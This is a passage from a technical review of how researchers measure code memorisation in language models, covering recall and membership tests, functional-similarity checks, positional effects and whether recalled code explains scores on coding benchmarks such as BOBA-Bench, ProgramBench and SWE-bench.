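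Larger models reproduce more of their training data. In the CodeGen-Mono family, the share of passages reproduced rose from 10% for the model with 350 million weights to 47% for the one with 16 billion. The largest model also completed 93% of the passages that the smallest could, so larger models mostly recite the same passages and others besides. Salerno and colleagues conclude that small models leak more of their fine-tuning data, but their table supports this only for the most repeated passages. In the other three rows, the 15B model reproduced more. A small open model's failure to reproduce a passage is therefore poor evidence about a large commercial model.

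Longer prompts also increase recall. StarCoder2-15B's rate on its original training data rose from 45.5% with 100 tokens of context to 54.9% with 250, and most of the gain came from the first tokens added.

The kind of text affects recall almost as much as repetition does. Salerno and colleagues sorted their passages by hand and found that StarCoder2-15B, given 100 tokens, completed 81% of the passages of dictionaries and similar stored data, 76% of licence notices, 35% of ordinary code and 8% of test code. A careful tester removes licences and tables from the score to prevent false alarms, but this increases the number of misses because the remaining text is the kind that models recite least.

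Further training on other material lowers the share of memorised passages a model can complete. After three passes over the new Java files, StarCoder2-15B could complete 23.5% of the original passages, down from 54.9%. The drop was largest for licences, from 76% to 12% with the shorter prompts. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found a similar decline in the CodeGen models, which their developers trained first on text and then on code. The 2B version could complete 57.5% of a set of memorised English passages after training on text, 31.0% after training on several programming languages and 20.2% after more training on Python. Some of the text a model can no longer complete may still be in its weights, as it can be in chat models that no longer recite their training data.

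### Code that behaves the same but reads differently

Text comparison also misses code that a model has learned but writes differently. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) measured how much training code several models could reproduce and found that most of the matches were approximate. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that their search for exact copies underestimates memorisation.

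Meeus and colleagues looked for functions that a model reproduces in behaviour but not in text. They studied four open models, OLMo-3 with 32 billion and 7 billion weights, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. In each case, the target model had trained on a particular collection of code, and the reference model was an earlier version from before that training. The collections covered Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. The researchers sampled functions at random from each collection and used a small language model to select the 7 to 10% that contained logic an owner might want to keep confidential. This left 5,000 functions per collection, or somewhat fewer for Rust and Go.

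Both models wrote each function's body from its signature and the code just before it. A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, then compared each body with the original in four steps:

1. It read the original function and its file, and designed ten inputs meant to reach every branch of the code. An input included the arguments and anything else the function reads, such as files or the replies of an outside service.
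2. It built an environment in which the function could run, with stand-ins for databases, web services and missing helper functions.
3. It ran the original and both generated versions on every input.
4. It recorded everything a caller could observe, including return values, errors, printed text, changes to objects and calls to other services.

The functional similarity between the original x and a generated version x* is the share of inputs on which these observations are identical:

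SIM(x, x*) = (1/N) · Σ (from k = 1 to N) 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(x*, Iₖ)]

Iₖ is the k-th input, Exec is the full record of what happened, and the bracket counts 1 if the two records match and 0 if they differ. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

- The target model's version had a similarity of at least 0.8.
- Its text had a BLEU score below 0.75 against the original, so a text comparison would not have flagged it.
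- The reference model's version had a similarity below 0.8.

With ten valid inputs, the first condition requires eight matches. The researchers chose 0.8 to tolerate small differences, such as raising an error where the original returns zero. They kept a comparison only if the original ran without error on at least eight inputs, produced at least two different results and executed at least 80% of its lines. About 90% of the functions passed these checks, or 80% for Rust. The agent was needed because real functions depend on so much surrounding code. The best simpler procedure had a language model write the inputs and setup code, with one chance to correct the setup, and it produced a valid comparison for only 12.8% of a set of Python functions.

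Across models and languages, 0.3 to 3.4% of the functions were functionally memorised, while 0.3 to 1.0% were memorised near-verbatim, meaning that the target model reached a BLEU score of 0.75 and the reference model did not. OLMo-3-32B had the highest functional rates, from 1.0 to 3.4%. Its rates were highest for Rust and C, and about half as high for Java and Go. The 7B version's rates ranged from 0.7 to 2.8%. For OLMo-3-32B, the text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that were flagged by running the code.

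The validity rules allow some lucky matches because they require only two different results. If a function returns `False` on eight of ten inputs, a body that always returns `False` would score 0.8. The reference model removes such a case only if it happens to take the same shortcut. The agent is instructed to look for varied behaviour before accepting a match, which should make these cases uncommon.

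#### Model judges as a cheaper substitute

The comparison takes two to five minutes per function, too long for a large codebase. Meeus and colleagues therefore tested whether faster measures could find the same functions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected 68% of the Python functions that running the code had flagged. Text measures detected 26 to 29%. With other prompts, the same judge model detected as little as 37%.

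When true matches are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make a large share of flags false. Among the 4,510 Python functions with a valid comparison, about 89 were truly similar. The judge would find about 60 of them and wrongly flag about 44 others, so roughly four in ten of its flags would be false. A tester could use a judge to draw up a shortlist and then run the shortlisted functions, but the list would miss about a third of the truly similar ones.

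#### Memory or skill

Comparison with a reference model keeps the test from counting ordinary coding skill as memory. On the C functions, the reference version of OLMo-3-32B matched the original behaviour in up to 6.3% of cases.

Comparison with an earlier checkpoint still has its usual weakness, because the target model may also have become a better programmer. Meeus and colleagues respond that their prompts never described what a function should do and that their filter kept only functions with meaningful logic. This is convincing for cases like the function with fixed values for particular cities, which a model could not work out from programming skill alone. It is less convincing for business rules that a good programmer might infer from a descriptive name, and the filter relied on a small model's judgement.

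The opposite error is just as likely. The reference version of StarCoder had already trained on the same Python code, and the target version only trained on it again. Part of the code used for OLMo-3 had also appeared in its earlier training. The count excludes any function that the reference model had already memorised, so for these sets the method measures only the memorisation added by repeated exposure. This may be one reason StarCoder's rate was so low, at 0.5% or less.

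A model that reproduces a function's behaviour from memory may not have learned it from a single repository. The researchers searched the Python training data for near-duplicates of each function. Functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced only in behaviour had on average fewer than one near-copy of their text but 83 counterparts with similar meaning and different text, compared with 14 such counterparts for functions it did not reproduce. The model had probably learned the logic from many variants. An owner who wants to keep that logic private has reason to worry wherever the model learned it, but reproduced behaviour is much weaker evidence about a particular repository than a recited comment or constant would be.

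### Where the prompt begins

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found that recall also depends on where in the training text a prompt starts. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights from scratch on 83 billion tokens. About 2% of the data came from public-domain books, including sets of 500 excerpts, with each set repeated a fixed number of times between 1 and 128. Each excerpt started at the first position of the model's 8,192-token context window and filled it.

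Given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, the 8B model wrote the next 8,000 tokens without an error for 248 of the 500 excerpts it had seen 128 times. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt started further into the excerpt, and longer prompts recovered only some of the loss. At the start of the window, however, short prompts worked best for the smaller models. The usual finding that longer prompts elicit more memorised text therefore depends on where the prompt begins.

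In another experiment, the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with unrelated text before training, so the repeated part always lay deep in the window. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, the share of the original's tokens that the output contains in the same order. After 128 repetitions, the 8B model's continuations scored 0.18, the level expected for two unrelated texts, compared with 0.97 without this replacement.

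The model had still learned a great deal about these passages. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so a perplexity of 10 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The perplexity of the correct continuation fell from 82 for excerpts seen once to 3.6 for those seen 128 times. A recall test would have detected none of this learning.

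The experiments used books and fairly small models, so the size of the effect for code is unknown. It could still matter a good deal, because a function in the middle of a long file was far from the start of the window during training, and model developers often put several files into one window, which moves most of them away from its start. The studies of code described above mostly prompted from the middle of files. Salerno and colleagues drew passages from anywhere in a file, and Meeus and colleagues used the lines just before each function. Both may have missed text that the same models would have reproduced if prompted from the top of the file. A tester can add a prompt that begins with a file's first line, although a chat service usually puts its own text before the tester's.

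### Mismatched versions, forks and vendored copies

A model can correctly recall a different version of a repository from the one being tested, even if the tested commit predates the knowledge cutoff. Training data may include one snapshot of the repository or several. Suppose the tester marks answers against version 5.0 of a library, but the training data mostly contained version 4.2, in which a function had one fewer parameter and no check for empty input. If the model reproduces the older function exactly, it will still fail an exact-match test.

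To avoid this, the tester can compare each answer with every release published before the knowledge cutoff and keep the best match. This also makes chance matches more likely, so the tester needs to do the same for the control repositories, using a similar number of versions.

Forks create a similar problem, because the copy in the training data may be someone's fork with renamed functions or a different folder layout. How many copies the model saw also depends on how the developer removed duplicates. CodeParrot's developers kept one copy of files that were identical after removing whitespace. Under that rule, a file that 100 forks left unchanged counts once, while a file that 30 forks each edited differently counts 31 times, including the original. The number of forks on GitHub is therefore a poor guide to repetition in training.

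Code that a filter excludes can still enter a training set through vendored copies, which are source files from one project kept inside another project's repository. StarCoder2's developers left out repositories under strong copyleft licences such as the GPL, but a copyleft file inside a permissively licensed project could still have got in. Salerno and colleagues cite research that found copyleft code even in collections described as excluding it. A model may therefore be able to recite parts of a repository that the owner kept out of the training set.

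Vendoring also changes paths. If a model was trained mostly on copies of a library inside other projects, it may place the library's files under `third_party/` or `vendor/`, and a test of file paths would mark those answers wrong. The tester can score the end of the path separately, or ask for the contents of a file and ignore its location.

Near-copies complicate the definition of exposure as well as scoring. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as part of the training data if the data contained any sequence within a chosen distance of it, because the model was trained on the content despite small differences. For a repository, this means deciding in advance whether a fork or an older release counts as the same repository.

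### What zero hits allow

Sometimes a test finds nothing at all. The limit of about 3/N for controls without a false alarm then applies to the model's success rate too. For n questions, all answered wrongly, the exact limit at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the rate at which a run of n failures would happen 5% of the time. For 20 questions it is 13.9%.

| Questions, all answered wrongly | Highest compatible success rate |
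|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A test of 20 functions would find nothing about 7% of the time even if the model could reproduce one function in eight, or 250 functions in a project of 2,000. To rule out a recall rate as low as the 0.74% that OLMo 2 showed on text that was certainly in its training data, the tester would need about 400 questions without a hit.

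The formula assumes that the questions are a random, independent sample of the repository, so the limit would be much higher if 20 functions came from only two files. It also applies only to the prompts, number of samples and scoring rule that the tester used. Refusals don't count as failures.

Even a success rate of zero on a recall test would not rule out that the model was trained on the repository. Cooper and colleagues show this with books. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages from a book in its training data with those it gave to passages from a newer book by the same author, which it could not have seen. One of the older books, *Killer Instinct*, was almost indistinguishable from the newer book it was compared with, and only one of its passages scored higher than anything in the newer book.

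*The Da Vinci Code* gave the opposite result. By the same comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% of it would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorised text was more probable than it would be if the model had never seen it, but the weakest passages would still take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to generate. No recall test could find those passages, because recall tests examine only what the model outputs.

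A tester can make a negative result more informative by running the same questions on repositories that the model is known to have trained on and that are about as widely copied as the target. The share of these that the test detects determines how much a miss should lower the odds of exposure. If the test detects 60% of them and raises no false alarms, a miss multiplies the odds by 0.4. If it detects only 5%, a miss multiplies them by 0.95, which hardly changes them. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so for those models the tester can only estimate the detection rate from models whose training data is public.

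### Membership tests

Membership tests, also called membership inference attacks, try to detect whether a piece of code was in a model's training data without making the model recite it. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which the detector has access only to the probabilities that the model gives to the code's tokens, and high probabilities suggest that the code was in the training data. Such a test could in principle detect the deeply placed excerpts that the models of Xu and colleagues had learned but could not recite.

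In practice, methods for detecting whether a function was in the training data work poorly on code. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on eight open code models. For each of Python, Java and C++, it used 1,600 functions from public training collections and 1,600 from code published after the models' release. Its main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training function scores higher than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

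| Method | What it compares | AUC | Training functions detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Average probability of the tokens | 0.612 | 10.6% |
| Min-K% (K = 30) | Average over the least probable tokens | 0.608 | 10.3% |
| Reference model | Probability under a larger and a smaller model | 0.583 | 14.0% |
| Neighbour | The code and slightly altered versions of it | 0.574 | 9.0% |
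| ReCaLL | The code alone and after unrelated new code | 0.796 | 28.1% |

These are averages for Python. The reference-model row covers only the four models that had a smaller relative available. Li and colleagues found that the first appearance of a variable name is improbable in both seen and unseen code, which hurts methods that focus on improbable tokens.

ReCaLL looks much better than the other tests, but it may have detected the age of the code. The functions outside the training data dated from 2024 or later, and so did the code placed before each sample. Li and colleagues suggest that this newer code probably made the new functions easier to predict. Perplexity may also have detected age. The training functions came from collections that the StarCoder and DeepSeekCoder families had used, and no public document shows that the CodeLlama models trained on them. Yet perplexity separated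 old functions from new ones better for both CodeLlama models than for any other. CodeLlama may well have trained on the same GitHub files, but a test that mostly responds to age would give the same result.

A negative result from these tests is also weak evidence that the model didn't train on the code. At a 5% false alarm rate, ReCaLL misses 72% of the functions that the model trained on, so a negative result multiplies the odds that the model trained on a function by 0.72 / 0.95, or about 0.76. For perplexity, the factor is 0.94.

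Averaging scores over a whole repository would reduce random error. If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.61 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between seen and unseen functions. The average over 100 independent functions varies by only 0.1 standard deviations, so the gap would be easy to see. But a gap due to the repository's age, style or difficulty would be just as visible, so averaging needs closely matched controls too.

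Membership tests are also sensitive to version differences. Li and colleagues altered the training functions and checked whether the methods still identified them. For StarCoder2-7B, reformatting the code lowered the perplexity method's AUC only from 0.608 to 0.600. Renaming variables and functions lowered it to 0.548. Replacing statements with equivalent ones in about a tenth of the lines lowered it to 0.517, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. ReCaLL did better, with an AUC of 0.766 after the same replacement. The scores may have dropped partly because the substitutes are unusual code to which any model would assign a low probability, but a fork or a later release could easily differ from the training copy by as much.

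Some methods train a classifier to detect whether code was in a model's training data, using a substitute model whose training data the tester controls. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (2025) notes that imitating a large commercial model this way is expensive and that small substitutes often behave differently. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, CodeMI, a classifier of this type, had an AUC of 0.511 and detected none of the training functions at a 5% false alarm rate.

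Most membership tests also need token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. GT-Match, one of the few that work without them, gives the model the start of a code sample and counts the sample as training data if the completion exactly matches the original. It is therefore a recall test, with the same limitations as other recall tests.

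## Whether recall explains benchmark success

Researchers built most recent recall tests because they suspected that models' benchmark scores come partly from memory. To check this, they have to connect what a model can recall with how well it does on tasks from the same repositories. Comparing different models doesn't settle whether recall raises scores, because larger models tend both to memorise more and to program better. Researchers have therefore compared one model's results across tasks, searched models' solutions for recalled code, and looked for tasks that a model could hardly solve without having seen the answer.

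### Recitation and success in BOBA-Bench

Cuadron and Gupta made the most direct comparison. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 coding requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python repositories. An agent works through a chain in order, building on the code it left after the previous request, and completes the chain if the repository passes all the hidden tests at the end. The agents worked offline, and the researchers removed later commits from the repositories, so an agent could not look up the developers' solution, but it could still remember it. Of the 4,404 distinct requests, only one is newer than the earliest knowledge cutoff the researchers checked.

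The researchers tested recall separately from the coding work. They gave each model the first 40% of a hunk from the developers' patches and asked it to write the rest. They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if its similarity to the original was at least 0.9. They repeated the test on hunks from the same repositories that were also written before the model's cutoff but were not in the benchmark.

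| Model | Benchmark hunks answered | Near-verbatim | Other older hunks, near-verbatim | Paired difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 407 | 19.2% | 13.8% | +4.0 (−1.7 to +10.2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 126 | 15.1% | 14.5% | +0.6 (−8.5 to +9.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 270 | 14.1% | 8.7% | +2.6 (−3.9 to +9.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 406 | 4.9% | 3.2% | +1.6 (−0.8 to +4.1) |
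| GPT-6 Astra | 407 | 1.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 (−2.1 to +1.7) |
| GPT-6.1 | 407 | 1.5% | 1.2% | +0.3 (−1.3 to +1.8) |
| GPT-5.6 | 406 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0 (−1.6 to +1.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 274 | 1.1% | 0.0% | +1.2 (0.0 to +3.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 395 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.0 (−1.0 to +1.0) |
| Kimi K3 | 407 | 0.7% | 0.9% | −0.4 (−1.7 to +0.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 97 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |

Good guessing explains little of the Claude models' results. GPT-6 Astra programs well enough to rank third among the ten models on the benchmark, but it continued only 1.7% of the hunks. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models did about as well on benchmark hunks as on code written after their cutoffs, so their few matches are probably guesses. Their low rates don't show that they have stored less than the Claude models, because they may be less likely to reproduce stored text exactly.

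The last column shows whether the models recite benchmark hunks more often than comparable code from the same projects, as they should if the benchmark's tasks had leaked into training. The researchers compared the two kinds of hunk within each repository, so the difference is not the same as one overall rate minus the other. For Opus 5.5, the paired comparison gives 4.0 points, while subtracting the overall rates gives 5.4.

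No Claude model's difference is clearly above zero, which suggests that the models know these repositories in general. The evidence does not rule out some extra recall of the benchmark hunks, since the interval for Opus 5.5 reaches 10.2 points. Both kinds of hunk also predate the cutoffs, so a model could have trained on both.

Claude Opus 5's 14.1% success rate is hard to interpret because it excludes the third of requests in which the model declined to reproduce source code verbatim. If Opus 5 received the same 407 hunks as Opus 5.5, its success rate would be 9.3% (38 successes) with every refusal counted as a failure and 43.0% with every refusal counted as a success. Opus 5 may therefore have memorised more of this code than Opus 5.5 or much less.

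#### Success on the repositories a model can recite

For each model, Cuadron and Gupta then split the repositories into those the model had reproduced near-verbatim and those it had not, and compared how often it completed chains from each group.

| Model | Repositories it could recite from | Completion rate there minus rate elsewhere | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | −4.6 points | −17.6 to +7.9 |
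| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | +8.9 points | −4.6 to +21.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | −7.2 points | −24.4 to +10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | +10.6 points | −7.3 to +28.4 |

Two models did better on the repositories they could recite and two did worse. All four intervals include zero, so recall had no measurable effect, but the intervals are wide. Cuadron and Gupta warn that "nonsignificance is not equivalence", meaning that failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. Judging by the width of its interval, the comparison for Opus 5.5 would reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points or more, and would usually miss a real advantage of five or ten points.

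The intervals are more informative about the models' ranking. At the top of the interval for Opus 5.5, recall would add 7.9 points to its completion rate on 56 of the 140 repositories. If those repositories have a proportional share of the chains, that is about 3.2 points overall. The same calculation for Opus 5 gives 5.2 points. Opus 5.5 completed 66.7% of chains, Opus 5 completed 61.6%, and GPT-6 Astra came third with 53.2%. Subtracting these upper estimates from the first two models' rates would not change the order.

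This calculation assumes that the researchers sorted the repositories correctly, but they probably missed some that a model could recite. The 407 hunks came from 140 repositories, or about three each. If a model could recite a fifth of the hunks in a repository, it would recite none of the three about half the time, and the repository would end up in the wrong group. Such mistakes shrink the measured difference between the groups. The groups may also differ in difficulty. Models tend to recite widely copied projects, and if those projects are also larger and more intricate, recall could help a model on them without raising its completion rate above its rate on the other group.

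#### The agents' own solutions

The researchers also looked for recited text in the agents' work. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of each model's submitted patches had a similarity of 0.8 or more to the developers' patch, and the Claude models' shares were not unusual. Patches similar to the developers' passed at about the same rate as dissimilar ones. For each model, the pass rates of the tenth of patches most like the developers' and the tenth least like them differed by no more than 2.7 percentage points.

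Opus 5.5 continued 27 hunks exactly, but its solutions as an agent contained on average only 20% of the lines in those hunks. The model evidently does not always reproduce original code that it can recite. In a chain, it builds on its own earlier code, where the developers' lines may no longer fit. It is hard to say whether 20% is high or low without the same figure for hunks that the model could not recite.

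Recall may also help little on BOBA-Bench. A language model wrote each request from the developers' hidden tests and was told to name every module, class, function and signature that the tests use, so an agent doesn't need to remember any names. Many failures also have nothing to do with the original code. In 44% of chains' first failures, the agent had broken something that already worked, and most of the tests it broke came from earlier requests in the same chain.

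### Rebuilding whole programs

A model has more room to recite memorised code when it writes an entire program than when it makes a small change. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests whether agents can rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. An agent can run the original program with any input and read its documentation and some of the test cases, but it has no internet access. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as solved only if the new program's output exactly matches the original's on every test, including the 34%, on average, that the agent never sees.

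One target is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, and the best version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably trained on the code they are supposed to reinvent. Epoch AI therefore screened the programs for signs of memorisation. The agents succeeded on several programs where the screen found none and failed on some where it found them. Epoch AI concludes that memory did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

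These results show that a model can rebuild a program without detectable recall of it, and can fail to rebuild one it recalls. Recall could still help a great deal. Suppose the screen flagged 10 of the 25 programs, and a model rebuilt 7 of those but only 3 of the other 15. These invented numbers are consistent with the previous paragraph, yet the model would be more than three times as likely to rebuild a flagged program as an unflagged one. Measuring the contribution of memory would require the solve rates for both groups and some way of matching the programs by difficulty. Like any recall test, the screen can also miss memorised code, so some of the unflagged programs may have been partly familiar to the model.

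#### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 200 programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

The results for famous programs limit how much recall could have helped. The source code of FFmpeg and of the PHP interpreter has been public for decades and exists in many copies, so every model has very likely trained on it. Yet the models did badly on these programs and much better on small utilities such as fzf, a terminal search tool, so exposure alone is not enough. Size is the obvious reason. FFmpeg has about 1.8 million lines of code, and models reproduce only a small part of what they train on.

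The researchers didn't measure how much text the new programs share with the originals, but they compared their size and structure. Solutions that passed at least three quarters of the tests had a median of 1,173 lines of code and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files in the originals. In these solutions, Opus 4.7 typically wrote 39 functions where the original had 133. The models had evidently not reproduced the originals' layout, but they could still have copied individual functions or remembered how a difficult part worked.

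One experiment tried to rule out copying by requiring each model to use a different programming language from the original. The scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell noticeably, while all three GPT models improved by 4.2% and the others barely changed. This drop would be expected if the Claude models had been drawing on memorised code, and the Claude family also recited the most in BOBA-Bench.

Another explanation is at least as likely. The original programs are mostly written in Rust, Go, C or C++. GPT-5.4 already wrote 79% of its programs in Python, so the rule rarely affected it. Opus 4.7 wrote only 14% in Python and favoured Rust and Go, so the rule often made it give up a language that suited both the program and the model. A model that remembers a program's design can reuse it in another language, so the rule stops it from reciting code but not from using its memory in other ways.

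#### Overlap with the original code

*E2E-SWE* provides the clearest case of heavily recited code in finished programs. Three Claude models each had at least 24 tasks where more than half of the 12-token runs in their code also appeared in the original repository. The researchers compared the models' results on these tasks with their results on the rest and concluded that heavy overlap does not guarantee a working program.

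A heavily recited solution can fail if the recited parts don't fit together or come from a different version than the one the tests were written for. The comparison has the same weakness as the one in BOBA-Bench, because the tasks with high overlap may be harder or easier than the rest for other reasons.

### Signs of recall in finished work

*ReproBAIT*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, combined two checks on finished work. In the first, a language model was instructed to search the transcripts of 72 attempts to rebuild biological AI tools for details of the original implementation that were neither standard design choices nor in the material given to the agent. The second measured the share of each agent's code that appeared in 25-token exact matches with the original.

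The judge labelled 7 of the 72 attempts as clear cases of recall and 17 as suggestive. All 7 clear cases involved ProteinMPNN, a protein-design tool from 2022 that is the oldest and most widely copied of the three. The table gives its results, averaged over three attempts. A score of 100% means the rebuilt tool did as well as the released one on the main measure, which is how often a tool picks the same amino acid as the natural protein.

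| Agent and material supplied | Clear / suggestive / no signs of recall | Code in 25-token matches | Score against the released tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, abstract | 2 / 1 / 0 | 6.3% | 101.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, paper | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1.6% | 109.5% |
| Kimi K3, abstract | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0.1% | 87.1% |
| Kimi K3, paper | 3 / 0 / 0 | 2.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, abstract | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0.0% | 82.1% |
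| GPT-5.6 Sol, paper | 0 / 2 / 1 | 0.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T, abstract | 0 / 2 / 1 | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T, paper | 0 / 3 / 0 | 0.2% | 76.7% |

More signs of recall did not consistently come with higher scores. Opus 5 had the most matching code and the best scores, but it copied less and scored higher with the paper than without it. The judge flagged five of the six attempts by Qwen3.8, which had the lowest scores, and only two of the six by GPT-5.6 Sol.

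The researchers also ran ProteinMPNN's released training code under the agents' conditions of 12 hours on a single graphics processor. The resulting model reached only 89% of the released tool's performance. An agent that reproduced the original code perfectly from memory would presumably have scored about the same, but all six attempts by Opus 5 scored at least 99%. Opus 5 must therefore have adapted the method to the short training time or aimed more directly at the scored measure, though remembering the original design could still have helped.

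The judge's labels are less reliable than they may appear in the table. It flagged more attempts when the agents had the full paper (14 of 36) than when they had only the abstract (10 of 36), perhaps because it mistook details taken from the paper for recalled ones. It also labelled three attempts at a molecular design tool "suggestive", although the tool's code has never been public. An agent could have remembered discussions of that tool, but not its code. For RFdiffusion3, a more complex protein-design tool published in September 2025, matching code never averaged more than 0.3%.

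*SWE Atlas* (2026) used a simpler check, similarity to the reference solution, on tasks where an agent restructures code. If models had recited the reference solutions, many attempts would have had a similarity close to 1, but the results were well below that. Similarity also depended on the software that ran the agent. GPT-5.4 scored 0.35 and 0.61 on the two similarity measures in OpenAI's Codex, but 0.08 and 0.14 in a minimal agent program. The model's memory is the same in both, so something else must explain such differences, possibly including internet access, which the researchers recommend disabling in future.

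All these checks look for copied code or for recall that is visible in the transcript. They can miss a model that recalls one fact and then writes everything else itself.

### Tasks that depend on unstated details

A single fact can decide whether a solution passes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One is the Django task whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't mention. The model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes, and also wrote in its reasoning that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. A programmer who had never read the release notes could have solved the problem in the issue and still failed the tests.

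OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 49 tasks the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not have, and in 26 they checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation` from Pylint. The description doesn't mention this name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails immediately.

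On such tasks, skill cannot easily make up for not having seen the fix. OpenAI concludes that models which saw the problems in training are more likely to succeed because they know what the tests leave unstated. The effect could be large, since thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

However, OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of the 31 tasks and does not report how many of the others show signs of recall. A model could also have guessed some of the unstated names. For example, Pylint's module already contained a function called `get_visibility`, and `get_annotation` follows the same naming pattern. GPT-5.2 is also newer than o3 and may have found legitimate solutions that neither o3 nor the reviewers expected. The published example shows that recall can determine whether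 a model solves a task, but not that it did so in all 31. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models to try to draw out the patches, which showed what they remembered but not whether remembering helped them solve the tasks.

This may be why BOBA-Bench and OpenAI's audit seem to disagree. BOBA-Bench tells the agent every name the tests use, so the kind of fact that helped GPT-5.2 is already in the request. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has only the bug report. Recall should matter most where a task leaves out something its tests require, and a benchmark can have many such tasks without anyone noticing.

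#### Faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro because of broken tasks, not contamination. Its researcher-supervised automated review found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and experienced software engineers found 249 (34.1%). The faults included tests that were too strict or let incomplete solutions pass, and descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements.

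Even so, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 72.6%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. With the engineers' higher count, the figure is 14.4%. Some of these successes are easy to explain, because the engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had tests that miss errors. To pass overly strict tests, a model needs luck, a good sense of the project's conventions or memory of the original change. OpenAI doesn't say which of these accounts for the successes. A recall test on these tasks would be a good way to find out, since memory would help most there.

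### Experiments that change what a model has seen

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure directly by training the models themselves. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models on web text containing different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores on MATH rose with the number of copies and with model size. Even one copy reduced the models' prediction error on MATH below the lowest level that the paper estimated training without the test could ever reach.

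Later training on fresh text weakened the effect. Later training on MATH's separate practice problems raised the scores of models that had seen few copies of the test but lowered the scores of models that had seen many.

The experiment leaves little doubt that exposure can raise scores, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on coding benchmarks. The largest model had only 344 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the training data included the complete test set. Training on an ordinary copy of a repository exposes a model to the fixed code, but not necessarily to the issue alongside it. The tasks also differ, since a memorised answer to a mathematics problem is a complete solution, whereas a coding agent still has to fit its change into the repository.

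Outsiders testing a commercial model can only change the task. Chen and colleagues did this by disguising repositories, which lowered success rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Some of that drop may occur because the disguised code is harder to read, but it is still the best available estimate of how much familiarity raises scores on that benchmark. Disguising a repository removes several kinds of familiarity at once, including knowledge of names and folders, which a test of exact recitation doesn't measure.

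Developers can also remove suspicious tasks before reporting a score. *SWE Atlas* notes that Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7 by screening SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version for problems that showed signs of memorisation. Comparing the scores with and without the flagged problems would give a rough idea of how much they contribute. However, a lower score without them could also mean that they were easier than the rest, since fixes that a model can recite are often short. Any memorised problems that the screen missed would still count towards the reported score.

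Using only new repositories avoids most, but not all, of these difficulties. Wu and colleagues tested three models on 580 RepoBench repositories created in the last months of 2023, after the models' reported cutoffs. About 15% of the repositories still showed strong signs of memorisation. Chance would explain some of these, but others reuse older code. All three models appeared to recognise one collection of Java projects for teaching, and GitHub has hosted a similar collection under the same name since 2018.
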